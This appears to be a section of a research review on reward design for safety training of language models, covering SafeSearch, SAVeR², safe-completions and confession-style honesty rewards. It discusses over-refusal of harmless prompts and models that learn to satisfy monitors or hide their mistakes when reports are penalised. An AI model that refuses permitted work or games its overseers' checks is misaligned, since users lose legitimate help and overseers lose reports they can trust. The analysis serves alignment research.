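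When Kim and Kumar added the first two rewards together, answer safety saturated early, while the reasoning reward kept rising and dominated the rest of training. This also affected harmless prompts, where the reasoning became more harmful and helpfulness fell. When they updated the model only on rollouts whose answers were not yet fully safe, the reasoning reward declined instead.

Applying each reward only to its own part of the output worked better than adding the rewards together. The words in the reasoning got one advantage and the words in the answer got another, each standardized separately. The resulting model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.910 for the version with added rewards and 0.892 for one with only the answer reward.

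This measure is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squared scores), which favors uneven results. A model with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 gets 0.79, while one with 0.75 on both gets 0.75. A perfectly safe model that refused every harmless request would still get 0.71, whereas its harmonic mean would be zero. Small differences in the combined number are therefore less informative than the two separate scores, which the paper also plots.

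Sun and colleagues would count much of this model's reasoning as a failure. Their safety reward requires both the reasoning and the answer to be free of harmful content, since a user may be able to read both. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer. A developer has to decide before training whether harmful content in the reasoning counts as a failure, because the two safety verifiers reward opposite behavior in the same text.

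### Separate prompts for each reward

Zhan and colleagues reward safety and usefulness on different prompts instead of adding the two rewards together. Their search agent trained on about 79,000 factual questions, where it was rewarded for correct answers, and about 12,000 harmful requests, where it received a safety reward. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer receives −1.5 and a safe one receives its helpfulness score, from 1 to 4. A safe and helpful answer might explain the relevant law or suggest a legitimate alternative. A small additional reward encourages safe search queries and penalizes unsafe ones.

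These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO. The first two columns show harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, the third shows the average helpfulness of the safe answers on StrongREJECT, and the last shows accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions:

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Helpfulness | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 38.3% |
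| SafeSearch | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 39.8% |
| SafeSearch without query reward | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 37.7% |
| SafeSearch without helpfulness score | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.70 | 38.5% |

Harmful answers almost disappeared without a loss in accuracy. Dropping the helpfulness score left the agent almost as safe but less helpful. A smaller agent with 3 billion parameters improved less, and 48.9% of its answers on WildTeaming were still harmful.

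The agent may also have become too cautious. It searched on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests before safety training and on 4.9% afterward. The main evaluation used ordinary factual questions and harmful requests but no harmless requests that look dangerous, so it would not have revealed the kind of over-refusal that Sun and colleagues found.

When the safety and capability rewards apply to separate prompts, they compete across the batch rather than within a GRPO group, since all rollouts in a group answer the same prompt. Zhan and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 0.1 in their GRPO version, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this factor. The balance between the two rewards therefore depends mainly on the mix of prompts, about 13% of which were harmful requests.

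This design assumes that developers can sort prompts in advance into those that need a safety check and those that need a correct answer, but the metformin request belongs in both groups. It also assumes that the judge can recognize unsafe answers reliably, because the helpfulness score rewards the agent for answers that are close to unsafe. If a bare refusal earns 1 and a fully helpful answer earns 4, the helpful answer has the higher expected reward unless the judge rejects it more than 55% of the time. The trained 7-billion-parameter agent didn't take such risks often, presumably because it had found answers that were both safe and useful.

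### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's 2025 safe-completions work, which Zhan and colleagues cite as the template for their helpfulness scores, multiplies helpfulness by safety. If safety is either 0 or 1, an unsafe response gets no reward and a safe one gets its full helpfulness score. Multiplying the scores also encourages the model to look for something useful to say instead of refusing.

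If the lowest helpfulness score is 0, a useless refusal and a dangerous answer both receive a reward of 0, so training does not favor the refusal. SafeSearch avoids this by setting the lowest helpfulness score to 1 and giving unsafe answers a negative reward.

With a graded safety score, helpfulness can again make up for risk. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 4 earns 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 1. Multiplying the scores therefore requires a safety verifier whose intermediate scores have a clear meaning. The tradeoff may be acceptable if 0.5 means the answer is probably harmless, but it probably isn't if 0.5 means the answer is half as dangerous as the worst possible one.

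### Protecting capability with gradient projection

SAVeR² adds four safety scores from a judge model into one safety reward, but it calculates the gradients for safety and reasoning separately. When they conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. Sun and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. Their proof gives a weaker result:

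safety tax after T steps ≤ (L/2) × (η_1² ‖d_1‖² + … + η_T² ‖d_T‖²)

Here η_t is the size of step t, d_t is the combined update direction, and L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change. The guarantee is first-order, meaning safety training does not harm reasoning in the limit of very small steps. For the step sizes used in practice, the formula allows a loss that can accumulate during training. The guarantee also covers only the average reward on the reasoning problems used in training, so it does not rule out the six-point drop on LiveCodeBench.

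Projection made a modest difference in the experiments. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems.

Projecting the safety gradient protects reasoning but not safety. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the reasoning gradient is (−2, 1). Projection changes the safety gradient to (0.2, 0.4), and adding the reasoning gradient gives an update of (−1.8, 1.4). This update raises reasoning by 5, as much as it would rise without a safety reward, and lowers safety by 1.8. A developer who considers safety more important would have to project the reasoning gradient instead.

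Projection also can't correct a mistaken safety judgment unless the mistake hurts reasoning. The model that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts was trained with projection. Its reasoning data consisted of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. These problems seldom look dangerous, so learning to refuse suspicious-looking prompts may not have conflicted with that data.

### A separate reward for honesty

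OpenAI's work on confessions, also from 2025, rewards honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions, and a judge rewards the report only for honesty. Admitting a fault in the report does not lower the answer's reward, because penalizing what a monitor sees can teach a model to satisfy the monitor.

The judge has to recognize a false report, but it doesn't have to decide whether the answer was good. Suppose an honest report earns 1, a false report that the judge detects earns 0, and a false report that it misses earns 1. If the judge detects 60% of false reports, a false report earns 0.4 on average, less than an honest one. If the judge can't detect some kind of violation, denying that violation earns as much as admitting it. The model may still admit such violations if it has learned a general habit of honesty from cases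 that the judge can check, but the reward does not ensure this.

Reporting a violation honestly also does not correct it. The answer still earns its own reward, so a developer who wants fewer violations must add a penalty, veto or constraint on the answer. If that penalty depends on what the model reports, the model can again earn more reward by hiding its mistakes.
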